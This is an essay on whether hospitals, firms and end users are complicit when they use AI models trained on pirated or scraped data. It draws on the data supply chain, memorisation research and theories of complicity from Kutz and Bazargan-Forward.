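# Complicity in the Use of AI Models Built on Wrongfully Obtained Data

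## What the question is and who is in the chain from data to user

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or computer code. Companies train them on very large collections of human work, much of it included without its authors' consent. The language model Olmo is one exception, trained on a curated and ethically collected dataset. But most large-scale training still uses mass-collected data with little regard to licences, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the views of the public and of AI practitioners. Some developers went further and copied from pirate sites. In 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had likely broken copyright law by pirating books for a permanent library, but held that the training itself was fair use, as 404 Media's *Judge Rules Training AI on Authors' Books Is Legal*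 reported.

Most people use a model built on wrongfully obtained data only after the data has been taken. A nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy up her notes did not copy anyone's book, had no say in the training data and probably could not find out what it included. Some people think that part of the wrong is hers, though it is hard to see how. DataEthics' *We Are All Complicit in Digital Theft of Copyright* makes the charge in its title and extends it to public bodies, including Danish municipalities that are trying out AI services. *Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that using a model, or even paying for a subscription, does no harm in itself, because investors' money and debt keep the industry going and users' fees hardly matter.

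Bowman also doubts that the copying was unethical in the first place. That is a separate dispute about the upstream wrong, meaning the original taking, copying or collecting of the data, whether the complaint is about copyright, privacy or research ethics. The question of complicity arises only if there was such a wrong. Even someone who is sure there was can still ask whether the nurse is complicit, because the nurse became involved only afterwards.

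### How data become a model

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes the making of a model as a supply chain. It starts with creative works, which people made for other purposes and which are useless for training one at a time. A *dataset builder* gathers them in bulk and puts them into a form that a training program can read. A *model trainer* chooses the model's design and trains the model on the dataset. Often a *fine-tuner* then trains it further on a smaller dataset, so that it does a narrower job better. A *deployer* makes the model available to other people, usually inside software that adds its own instructions and filters. The *end user* types a request and receives an output, which is the only part of the chain most users see.

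One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, both assembled its library and trained models on it. The chain also does not always run in one direction. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that a deployed service may let its customers fine-tune models themselves, and that a model's output can become data.

The trainer passes a file of *weights* to everyone further down the chain. These are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. To train a language model, a program takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After many repetitions, the weights encode a lot about which words tend to follow which. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic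 "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The dog barked at the", where a trained model may rate "cat" as more likely than "chair" or "moon". To write a reply, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next one. This doesn't require the dataset, so the model would work just as well if the trainer deleted every book.

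### What remains of the data, and why it is hard to take out

A model's weights are too small to hold intact copies of most of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, as saying in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That works out to one or two bytes per image.

Some works still survive almost whole in a model's weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. The study cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is normally tiny because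 it is the product of the probabilities of 50 tokens. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The study counted a passage as memorized, meaning that the weights encode that specific text, if the probability was at least 0.1%.

By this measure most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the major exception. Given a few words from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it generated all 304 pages with a 99.2% match to the original. According to Lemley and Cooper, the same procedure applied to Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, produced a plausible story that did not reproduce the book. This failure does not prove that the model memorized none of the book, since another prompt might extract some of it. Estimates of how much of their training data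 models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, depending heavily on the model, the data and the extraction method. A deployer's filters can also block memorized text, so a hospital could run a model that contains most of a novel and never see a line of it.

Suppose the hospital finds out and wants the books removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can't be deleted like a record from a database, because there is no way to locate a single training example in the weights and cut it out. The reliable method is to remove the unwanted data from the dataset and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights instead. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines their aim as a model indistinguishable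 from one trained only on the remaining data. In practice, they approximate this by balancing the removal of unwanted material against the preservation of everything else.

Even retraining a model without certain data may not fully remove that data's influence. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested unlearning on image and language models whose training data contained many samples similar to the ones they wanted to remove. Most methods did not eliminate the targeted samples' influence, and neither did retraining from scratch. This could happen with a well-known novel, since the web is full of quotations from it, reviews and plot summaries. A deployer can still use a filter to block certain outputs, but filtering does not change the model's weights.

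The parties nearest the end user have the least power to remove the effect of wrongfully obtained data from a model. Retraining takes the original dataset and a great deal of computing power, and a hospital normally has neither.

### Principals, accomplices and people who owe something anyway

The terms for sharing in someone else's wrong come largely from criminal law. The *principal* commits the wrong. An *accomplice* shares responsibility for it, and complicity is the relation that makes her an accomplice. Under the Anglo-American doctrine that *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward 2017) sets out, a person becomes complicit by intentionally aiding or encouraging the principal, and the law then treats her as if she had committed the crime herself. Her liability derives from the principal's, but she incurs it through her own conduct, unlike a commanding officer who has done nothing wrong and must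 answer for his subordinates purely because of his position.

Lawyers disagree about the state of mind that complicity requires. Some hold that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, and others that she need only know she is helping. The law treats an accomplice as though she had committed the crime herself, but it does not treat an accessory after the fact, who helps only once the crime is complete, in the same way. A hospital that buys a finished model seems even further removed, since it may not have helped whoever copied the data. Whether that clears the hospital of complicity depends partly on whether the wrong ended with the copying or whether new purchases pay for more copying.

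The question concerns duties as well as blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between responsibility as fault for what has happened and responsibility as the duties a person has. A person can have a *remedial duty*, which is a duty to repair, compensate or return, without being at fault.

Suppose Anna buys a stolen bicycle second-hand from a respectable shop at a normal price, and six months later the owner recognises it and produces the frame number. Anna has done nothing wrong, but most people would still say that she should hand it over and try to get her money back from the shop. Now suppose the thief had a friend who kept watch in the street, and the police stopped the thief round the corner and returned the bicycle undamaged within the hour. The friend is as much to blame as if the thief had got away. He may owe an apology, but he has nothing to return or pay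 for.

A person can owe compensation even for doing the right thing. In a well-known example from Joel Feinberg, a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people wouldn't blame him but would still think he owes the cabin's owner something. Tannenbaum argues more generally, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, that a person can be morally responsible for a harm even if the act was neither wrong nor blameworthy. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that fair punishment depends on responsibility for wrongdoing, while fair compensation depends on responsibility for the harm caused. A lab that could show its copying was justified by the good its model does might therefore still owe money to the writers whose work it copied.

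The comparison with the bicycle is misleading in one respect, because Anna can give the bicycle back and the hospital has nothing comparable to return. If the hospital has a remedial duty, it must take another form, such as paying, pressing its supplier to pay, or no longer using the model.

### An invented chain

In a hypothetical example, a dataset builder copies 100,000 books from a pirate library, and a lab trains a general language model on them. A firm fine-tunes the model on nursing manuals it has licensed. A hospital deploys the fine-tuned model on its wards, where a nurse uses it to draft handover notes.

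| Party | Role | Knows | Pays | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Dataset builder | That the library is a pirate one | Nothing | No money; gives the dataset away and earns some standing among researchers |
| Lab | Model trainer | Where the books came from | Nothing for the books | Avoids 50 million dollars in licence fees |
| Firm | Fine-tuner | Has read press reports that the lab used pirated books, and has not asked | A fee to the lab | Earns 2 million dollars |
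| Hospital | Deployer | That AI companies in general face such accusations; nothing about this model | A subscription to the firm | Saves 200,000 dollars |
| Nurse | End user | Nothing about the training data | Nothing | Saves ten hours of work |

The lab saves 500 dollars a book, and this is the only gain in the table that the authors might otherwise have received. The hospital saves money because its staff spend less time on paperwork. If the lab had paid for the books, the hospital would probably have paid a somewhat higher subscription and still saved nearly as much. The hospital pays the firm and the firm pays the lab, but no money reaches the authors or the builder, who committed the original wrong.

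How much the hospital ought to know is less clear than how much it does know. A real case gives some idea of the work needed to find out more. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad et al., 2024) traced the descendants of PLIP, a model for reading pathology images, and found at least four published medical models that relied on it. PLIP's makers had trained it on Twitter data and on 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a web-scraped collection in which the Stanford Internet Observatory later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. It is uncertain whether any of those were among the 32,000. Each model took at least two hours to check, and the whole search took more than 60, because the records of where models and their data came from were scattered across papers and documents in different formats. A hospital could pay a specialist for 60 hours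 of work, but a nurse could not, and neither could trace a model whose trainer keeps its data secret.

Philosophers have begun to ask about parties in the hospital's position. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) considers two objections to a university letting its students use AI. One is that the university's own conduct makes some harm worse. The other is that the university takes part in something wrong, whether or not it makes a difference. He discusses exploited labour, energy use and privacy, and says that the same reasoning applies to scraped data. Neither objection covers the case of Anna and her bicycle, or a wrong spread so widely that no single culprit stands out. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, addresses widely spread wrongs by drawing on the political philosopher Iris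 Marion Young, who argued that individual liability is too narrow a model for structural injustice.

Blame or duty might pass from the builder to the nurse in four ways. Someone who takes part in a common undertaking, and means to do her share of it, may become answerable for the wrongs that others commit in the course of it. Someone who causes part of the wrong answers for what her own conduct adds, for instance if her money helps to pay for the next round of copying. Someone who benefits from the wrong may owe the authors something simply because she is better off through what someone else did to them. And someone who shares in an unjust system may have a duty to help change it because her ordinary work keeps it going, even if nobody could fairly blame her for it.

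## Arguments over whether the data were wrongfully taken

Complicity requires that someone else did something wrong. Lepora and Goodin define it as contributing to another's wrongdoing. Gardner's *Complicity and causality* starts from a broader definition, which includes any wrongful association with what another person did, but this also requires that the other person did wrong. If the lab was entitled to copy the books, the hospital that uses its model is not complicit, whatever it knew and however much it saved.

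Duties that arise without blame also depend, less obviously, on whether anyone had a claim to what was used. Feinberg's backpacker owes something for the furniture he burned because it belonged to the cabin's owner. If he had burned fallen branches on common land, he would owe nobody anything. So even someone who cares only about who should pay the writers has to say what claim the writers had.

The law alone cannot settle whether the data were wrongfully taken. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, objects that public debate confuses what is unethical with what is illegal. It accepts that AI companies have taken creative work unethically but argues that copyright is a poor remedy.

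### Who was wronged, and whether the wrong is over

People who object to how AI companies got their data are making at least five different complaints, often on behalf of different victims.

Piracy, which the builder in the invented chain committed, is the plainest form of wrongful taking. The legal victim is the copyright holder, and *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that many working authors have transferred their copyrights to publishers, labels or studios. British law also gives authors "moral rights", such as the right to be credited, but the study found no law or policy document that applied them to training data. The copying is soon over, unless a lab keeps the files and copies them again for each training run. If a model has memorized a book, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first *Harry Potter*, handing over its weights may also mean handing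 over a copy of the book.

Scraping, in which a program downloads web pages in bulk, is different because the pages were free for anyone to read. The complaint is that they were downloaded against the owner's wishes. Many owners state their wishes in a small text file called robots.txt, which Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe as a request with no legal force. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes similar statements forbidding AI training on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent books. These probably have no legal force either, but they make it hard to claim that the authors would have agreed if asked. The statements cover training as well as downloading, so each new training run goes against the author's wishes again.

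A breach of privacy or consent wrongs the people whom the data are about, even if they own no rights in the data. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other sites without telling the people in them, and used them to build a facial recognition tool for which police forces are among the users. Even people who agree may not know what they are agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who records audiobooks for a speech system that can later imitate her making a political endorsement. They also argue that she cannot effectively withdraw her consent. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but the influence of her recordings stays in the model's weights.

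If that is right, the wrong continues after the data are collected, and a hospital that uses such a model is involved in it. The argument is convincing for the voice actor, since the model can still generate speech in her voice. It is weaker for someone whose holiday photograph was one of several billion and who could never be recognised in anything the model produces. Her photograph has left some trace in the weights, but it is hard to say how that trace affects her.

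The charge of labour exploitation concerns the people who prepare the data and correct the model. de Fine Licht cites workers in Kenya and Nigeria who handled offensive and traumatic material for as little as $1.50 an hour. They agreed to the work and were paid, so the charge is that the terms were unfair. It applies again whenever a company hires more people on those terms. *ARTificial* warns that a campaign fought through copyright could win payment for the illustrators whose pictures went into the dataset but nothing for the workers who labelled them.

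Finally, some datasets have contained images of child sexual abuse, where making the image was itself a crime. The child is the victim, first of the abuser and then of everyone who copies or looks at the image. No licence or payment could have made the collection acceptable. Deleting the files stops the copying, but a model trained on them may still be able to produce similar images. Nobody disputes that this is wrong, but Goetze (2024) notes in *AI Art is Theft* that it isn't clear how many models still in operation were trained on versions of LAION-5B that contained such images.

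### Goetze's argument from labour

Most of the philosophical dispute is about ordinary creative work that developers scraped from the open web. Goetze defends the artists who call this theft, but he first rejects several things they might mean. It was not a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. It is not mainly plagiarism either, since image generators seldom reproduce a training image. Imitating a style comes closer. Soon after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, users found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt gave them better fantasy scenes, and Rutkowski says that interest in his work fell. But novices also imitate artists they admire, and many people use image generators without imitating anyone in particular.

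What remains is theft of labour. Goetze takes the idea from a protesting artist who compared developers to people who build robots that harvest a farmer's wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. He supports it with John Locke's account of property, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials she is entitled to use mixes her labour with them, and so owns what she makes.
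3. Artists work on materials that are free to all, such as ideas, techniques, stories and pictures in the public domain.
4. Artists therefore own their pictures.
5. To use what someone owns without the consent she is due is a kind of theft.
6. Developers used billions of pictures to build image generators, and did not get that consent.
7. Image generators therefore rest on theft.

The second premise has long been disputed. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. Goetze mentions Nozick's doubts about mixing labour and sets them aside. Even if the premise is true, it leaves open how much the owner controls. The owner of a picture might be entitled to stop others from selling prints of it, but not from counting how often it uses blue. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) criticises two ideas often used to fill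 this gap: that anything of value must belong to someone, and that unauthorised copying is wrong in itself. The first criticism mostly does not apply to Goetze, who relies on self-ownership rather than value. The second does apply, because the fifth premise needs some explanation of why using a picture is wrong when the artist loses nothing by it.

On his account, theft is wrong because it disregards the owner's consent, whether or not she loses anything. But artists learn from each other's pictures all the time and hardly ever ask permission. If that is not theft, it is hard to see why training a model should be.

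Goetze replies first that consent depends on what people expect. Artists who put their work online expect other artists to learn from it, and most are glad about it. They did not expect developers to train AI models on it, and many did not know that anyone was collecting pictures for that purpose. He compares them to people who post personal news on Facebook for their friends and then find that the company has used it to target advertisements. He argues that developers have to ask permission for any use that a shared understanding does not cover.

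This is the best part of the case, and it relies very little on Locke, but it needs a rule for uses that nobody foresaw. Goetze borrows one from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who hold that taking information from others is normally impermissible and give the example of secretly copying someone's notes. Legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig think that online the presumption is that taking information is normally permissible. The reply also weakens with time, since anyone who posts a drawing today knows about scrapers. But people can expect something without accepting it, as those who live near a busy road expect noise and may still object to it.

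Goetze's second reply concerns fairness. Locke allowed people to take from what is common only if they left enough, and as good, for others. Image generators don't use up pictures, but they work so fast and on such a scale that they crowd out artists, while the gains go to large technology companies. This may well be unjust, but the injustice is not in how the developers got the data, since a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would put the same illustrators out of work. Goetze more or less grants this when he says that paying royalties would leave the unfairness in place. This matters to someone choosing between models, because using a licensed one avoids the objection about consent but not the one about jobs.

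He adds that repeatedly taking artists' work without asking damages their self-respect, and that the whole argument extends to text, video and sound. If the argument succeeds, it also covers the nurse's chatbot.

### Shoemaker's reply

Shoemaker (2024) treats the charge of theft as a claim about what copyright law should forbid, and argues that it should not forbid training AI models on artists' work. An artist might complain that she is losing customers to the model, that others profit from her work without paying her, or that she has lost control of her style. The first complaint is serious, but weavers who lost their living to power looms had the same complaint, and nobody thinks that was theft. The other two apply just as well to human artists, who build on earlier work without paying for it and pick up each other's styles.

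A right strong enough to stop all these uses would resemble a patent. A patent restricts the use of an invention much more than copyright restricts the use of a picture, so patents are much harder to get. An inventor has to show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, whereas anyone who makes an original drawing gets copyright in it automatically. If every drawing came with something like a patent, artists would need permission from everyone who had influenced them, and most would probably pay more to large media companies than they received.

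Shoemaker also considers a narrower right that would cover only AI training, and calls it ad hoc. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes such a right, partly because AI systems can process so much material. That seems a respectable reason, since a difference in scale can justify a different rule. Most people don't mind a neighbour noticing when they leave the house, but would mind a camera on every corner recording it for the whole town, even though each camera does only what the neighbour does. Defenders of the right still have to explain how the scale of AI training affects the person who objects.

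Much of the reply depends on the claim that a finished image generator contains no copies. Shoemaker compares the generator to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre records the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures, and how these tend to go together. No page of the notebook is a copy of a sculpture. The comparison seems about right for most works. But *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) treats reproduction of training data as a practical risk in large models, and Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter* shows how extensive it can be. If a sculptor could use the notebook to rebuild the *Venus de Milo* to within a millimetre, the notebook would contain a copy in any sense that matters.

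The comparison also doesn't justify piracy, because the museum visitor had a ticket and the builder had no equivalent. A judge can allow the training and still condemn the piracy, as happened with Anthropic. Shoemaker does think that artists have something to complain about. The essay ends by comparing AI images to an invasive plant that may crowd out the native plants growing in the same soil, and it recommends public money for the arts.

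### McIntyre's two arguments, and Bozenhard's objection

In "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (2026), James McIntyre tries to find a right that would stop AI training without restricting human learning. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), Bozenhard describes McIntyre's two attempts and criticises the second.

McIntyre first supposes that creators do have a strong, patent-like right over their work. When a person learns from a novel, her freedom of thought usually outweighs the novelist's right. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the novelist's right. This would answer Shoemaker's worry about artists needing permission from everyone who influenced them, but McIntyre ends up doubting that authors have such a strong right. Another problem is that the people who train the model do have freedom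 of thought. A linguist who runs a thousand novels through a computer to see how the use of "shall" has changed is using a machine to think with. An engineer might describe training in the same way, so anyone making this argument needs a reason to accept the linguist's use and reject the engineer's.

McIntyre prefers the second argument, which does not depend on strong rights over works. An art gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid them to take photographs. In the same way, he argues, the owner of a website may admit people with browsers but bar the crawlers that collect data for AI training. This gives a clear basis for treating people and machines differently, because the owner is choosing which copying tools to allow on the site.

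Bozenhard objects that this right protects the wrong people. It belongs to the gallery or the website, and most artists have little influence over either. McIntyre expects creators to negotiate, which a few famous ones could do. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its models on public posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who needs Instagram to find customers has to accept this or lose that way of reaching them.

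Evidence from elsewhere in the creative industries supports his pessimism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that music labels and publishers often fail to pass payments on to artists. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* quotes a British government assessment that most reported licensing deals are between large rights holders and large AI developers. Stronger rights for site owners might have other drawbacks too. Noble warns on the website Techdirt that a proposed system for identifying crawlers would let sites shut out competitors and dissidents as well as AI companies.

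None of this shows that McIntyre is mistaken about the wrong. Ignoring a site's refusal to be crawled may well wrong the site's owner, and someone further down the chain could be complicit in that wrong. But the victim would then be the site's owner, so a hospital that wanted to make amends would owe something to the owner and perhaps nothing to the illustrator. When Meta trains on Instagram posts, the site's owner has agreed, so on this argument alone nobody has been wronged. The argument also doesn't cover a novelist whose printed book someone scanned, because she had no website from which to exclude crawlers.

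Bozenhard's own proposal starts from what he calls *inspirational responsibility*, the responsibility that creators have for how they use each other's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey*, blame a plagiarist for taking credit for someone else's work, and ask either of them to explain himself. An AI model cannot give reasons or deserve blame. Bozenhard thinks that creative life would suffer if nobody answered for how they used others' work, because people would care less about originality and giving credit. He takes this as a reason to restrict AI training but not human learning.

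The difference Bozenhard points to is real, but it is unclear whether it makes training a wrong to anyone. A photocopier isn't responsible for anything either, and we hold the person who used it responsible. Bozenhard considers the reply that developers could be responsible for what they put into a model, and says that responsibility might then be spread among too many people. That is a practical difficulty and hardly shows that nobody is responsible. He also admits that he has yet to say what property right would follow from his idea. So far, the idea gives a reason to regret the change more than a way to identify who was wronged.

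### Using a model when the wrong is in doubt

Reasonable people can disagree about whether training on openly available work wrongs its authors. They disagree much less about piracy, and not at all about images of child abuse. A hospital may be right to say that "the ethics of AI training are contested", but that does not address the pirated books.

The firm in the hypothetical chain may not know what went into the model, or whether using such material was wrong. Ignorance of the facts is a familiar excuse, unless someone has taken care not to find out. The firm has read that the lab used pirated books and has never asked the lab about it, so it cannot rely on that excuse for long.

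Doubt about right and wrong is harder to deal with. One approach treats it as a risk. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) describes this view using the example of a homeowner who sensibly buys fire insurance even though she doesn't believe her house will burn down. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its model was trained on books copied without permission, and a 50% chance that such training wrongs the authors. If the two are independent, it faces a 25% chance of being involved in a wrong. The lab knows where its books came from, so its figure is 50%. On this approach, parties further along the chain tend to have more doubt, so they should give up less to be safe. If an equally good model trained on licensed text costs 5,000 dollars more, the hospital should probably buy it, but it need not abandon a tool that saves it 200,000 dollars.

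Harman rejects the approach. She argues that people should do what morality actually requires, however unsure of it they are. If doubt could change what they ought to do, then a sincere but false moral belief would excuse them, and a slave owner who was certain that slavery was just would be blameless, which Harman thinks cannot be right. If she is correct, the hospital's responsibility depends on whether training actually wrongs the authors, and uncertainty about that is no defence if it does.

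The slave owner is a convincing example because it is so hard to believe that he thought about the matter honestly. But it seems wrong to blame a hospital manager who has read both Goetze and Shoemaker and still can't decide as heavily as someone who knew that the authors had been robbed and didn't care, even if Goetze is right. Honest doubt on a hard question should therefore reduce blame a good deal. The lab has a weaker claim to that reduction. It had lawyers, and it stood to save 50 million dollars by believing that its copying was harmless, which is a reason to distrust the belief.

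A duty to pay the authors or give something back depends on what happened to them, not on what the manager thought about it. If someone tells Anna that her second-hand bicycle is stolen and the evidence is unclear, she need not hand it over at once, but she should not sell it or file off the frame number while the question is open. Similarly, the hospital should keep a record of which models it has used and write into its contract that the supplier will pay if the authors' claim proves valid, rather than simply wait for the law to decide. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* found no general, binding means of redress for training that developers completed before the new rules on transparency, licensing and opting out took effect.

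## Complicity as taking part: shared intention and endorsement

The builder copied the books before the nurse opened the chatbot, and would have copied just as many without her. One objection that de Fine Licht considers against universities is that they take part in a wrong whether or not they make a difference. This implies that the nurse's lack of influence on the copying is not a complete defence, though most people would take it as one.

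Suppose three people agree to stab a man to death. Each wounds him once, and any two of the wounds would have killed him, so he would have died even if any one of them had held back. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for his death, which can't be right. Something else must connect each attacker to the killing, and the same thing might connect people further down the chain to the copying of the books.

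### Kutz's Complicity Principle

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gives an influential answer in *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000). His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* reports that 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part and about 35,000 civilians died. More recent estimates are lower, but the argument does not depend on the number. If 999 aircraft had flown, just as many people would have died. No crewman made a difference to the total, and none could have stopped the raid. Two common-sense principles would therefore excuse all 8,000. One is that I am responsible for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and the other is that I am responsible only if I could control whether it happened.

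Kutz replaces these with a Complicity Principle, which states the basis of accountability and its object, or what a person is accountable for. A person becomes accountable by intentionally participating in a wrong or harm that other people bring about. She is then accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

For Kutz, to participate is to act on a *participatory intention*, an intention to do my part in something we do together. My part is whatever I ought to do if we are to reach a goal we share. If I buy the cheese for a picnic and you buy the wine, each of us can say "we had a picnic", though only I can say "I bought the cheese". The participants' goals have to overlap, so that some outcome would satisfy all of them. They don't have to care about the result, or adjust to each other as they go, as two people out for a walk do. Kutz keeps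 these conditions weak so that they cover employees who say they are only doing their jobs and members of criminal gangs whose leaders keep each task separate.

Someone can be accountable in this sense without being guilty of murder. Levine thinks nobody should accuse a Dresden crewman of homicide, but that the crewman has a permanent moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa did not have. He owes regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. There would be something wrong with a crewman who said he didn't care because just as many people would have died without him.

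Kutz distinguishes between people who set a group's plan and people who carry out tasks within it, though critics have complained that he makes every participant answerable for the whole. In his example of a company that sells landmines, three employees are all complicit, but to different degrees. The vice-president for sales has to think about what the mines do, and perhaps even praise their destructiveness. An engineer who designs control modules need not intend that anyone sell them to a country at war, and the shipping clerk is even less central.

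### Whether anyone in the chain shares a plan

Whether the builder and the lab share a plan depends on why the builder copied the books. If the lab commissioned the dataset, they plainly do. If the builder published it so that people could train language models on it, and the lab did so, their goals overlap even if they never communicated. But if the builder wanted to help linguists count words, the lab is using the dataset for a plan of its own.

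Timing is a problem even in the second case, because the builder had finished copying before the lab arrived, and nobody can intend to take part in something that has already ended. The lab can share in the later stage of making a model from books that nobody paid for, but it can't join in the original copying unless it had an understanding with the builder beforehand. This hardly helps the lab, because it made its own copies of 100,000 books when it downloaded the dataset, knowing where they came from, and it is a principal for those copies.

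The firm is a harder case. Suppose it chose the lab's model for its breadth. The model can handle slang, abbreviations and a relative's rambling account of a fall because the lab trained it on so many different books, so the firm wants exactly what the taking made possible. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist whose work in a university lab is funded by the US Defense Department and involves technology with likely military uses. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Someone might say the same of the firm, whose fine-tuning would be pointless without everything that came before it.

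The comparison fails because Miriam's work serves the Defense Department's purpose, while nothing the firm does with its nursing manuals helps anyone to copy a novel. The firm wants a broad model and would be just as happy if the lab had licensed every book. The firm is more like the reporter in one of Levine's hard cases, who travels with an army unit in Iraq and depends on the soldiers to reach her story but isn't taking part in their war. Levine leaves open whether she owes an account of herself if the unit kills a civilian. The firm would certainly owe one if it had signed up before the training began and told the lab what kinds of books it wanted, because it would then have taken part in collecting them.

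The nurse does intend to act with others, since a handover is a joint task for two shifts and she writes her notes so that the next shift can continue her work. But the ward's task shares no goal with the lab's work. The hospital is in much the same position. It might be more involved if it owned part of the lab, since Levine holds that people who choose to buy shares in a company are implicated in its negligence even if they had no reason to know of it. On that view, a hospital whose pension fund holds shares in the lab would be more implicated than one that only uses the lab's model.

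### From intending to knowing

Kutz admits that his principle does not cover motorists whose exhaust fumes together damage the climate, because nobody drives in order to pollute. One proposed amendment replaces intentional participation with knowing contribution. A person is then accountable for what others do if she knows, or ought to have recognised, that she is contributing to a harm that results from everyone's contributions together. The second half of the principle is unchanged. How much blame she deserves depends first on how closely her role ties her to the harm, and then on how much she did in that role. A motorist deserves very little, and none if she had a good enough reason to drive.

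This seems to include the firm, which has read that the lab used pirated books. The hospital has only a general suspicion, and the nurse has no reason to suspect anything. It is less clear what the firm knowingly contributes to, since the builder's copying is over, unlike climate change. The amended principle applies only to ongoing harm, such as labs copying more books for their next models or authors losing work to chatbots. Authors would lose that work even if the lab had licensed everything, so this harm cannot make anyone complicit in the taking.

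The amendment may also be too broad. Levine describes the Washington Beltway, where nearly everyone drives too fast and at least one person a day is killed. A single driver who slowed down would make the road slightly more dangerous. A driver who keeps up with the traffic drives fast knowing that fast driving kills people. The amended principle therefore seems to make her complicit in the deaths, even though she is driving as safely as anyone can. A defender could say that she is implicated but justified. But being implicated would then mean so little that a hospital could accept the charge without changing anything it does.

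### Asking someone else to act

Bazargan-Forward also thinks that people can be liable for wrongs they did not cause, but explains this by agreements between people. If someone agrees to act for you towards a goal you have set, you can be liable for what she foreseeably does in pursuing it. In one example, a disabled woman asks a friend to clean her front yard, and the friend agrees. The friend later drives past the yard without realising whose it is, cleans it because she hates the sight of it, and recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids. The request did not cause the damage, but Bazargan-Forward holds that the woman owes the neighbours for their orchids because the friend had agreed to clean the yard for her, and that she would owe nothing if she had never asked.

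This case is so odd that it is hard to be sure about, but a second one is more convincing. A villain asks other criminals for money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of them send small sums that add up to far more than she needs. Any one donation might go unspent. But each donor has accepted the villain's promise to spend the money on a murder, and could complain if she spent it on a holiday instead. She is acting on the donors' behalf, so each of them is liable for the killing.

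Accepting a promise may seem too minor to make anyone liable for murder. Bazargan-Forward replies that the relation comes in degrees. It is stronger if both parties see one as acting for the other, if a lot is at stake, and if the agreement is formal.

The hospital has a formal agreement with the firm, and the firm has one with the lab. Whether these agreements make them complicit depends on what each party asked for in them. The firm agreed to supply software that drafts notes, and the lab had copied the books before anyone asked for that. In the same way, the woman would not have been liable if her friend had cleaned the yard before she asked. Future copying is different. If the firm pays the lab for a new version every year that covers recent books, the lab's next round of copying serves a purpose the firm has set. The firm has read the press reports, so it can also foresee how the lab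 is likely to obtain those books. If the contract required licensed text, and both sides meant it, further piracy would fall outside what the firm had asked for. The hospital can put the same requirement into its contract with the firm. The nurse has agreed to nothing except perhaps some terms of use, which entitle her to a service and do not require anyone to copy a book.

Bazargan-Forward accepts that the account does not match the criminal law. A woman with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and distracts the police by pretending to need help. The robbers never learn of this, so they cannot be acting for her, but the law treats her as an accomplice. Bazargan-Forward says she is liable simply because she helped cause the robbery's success.

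### Whether taking part is enough without an effect

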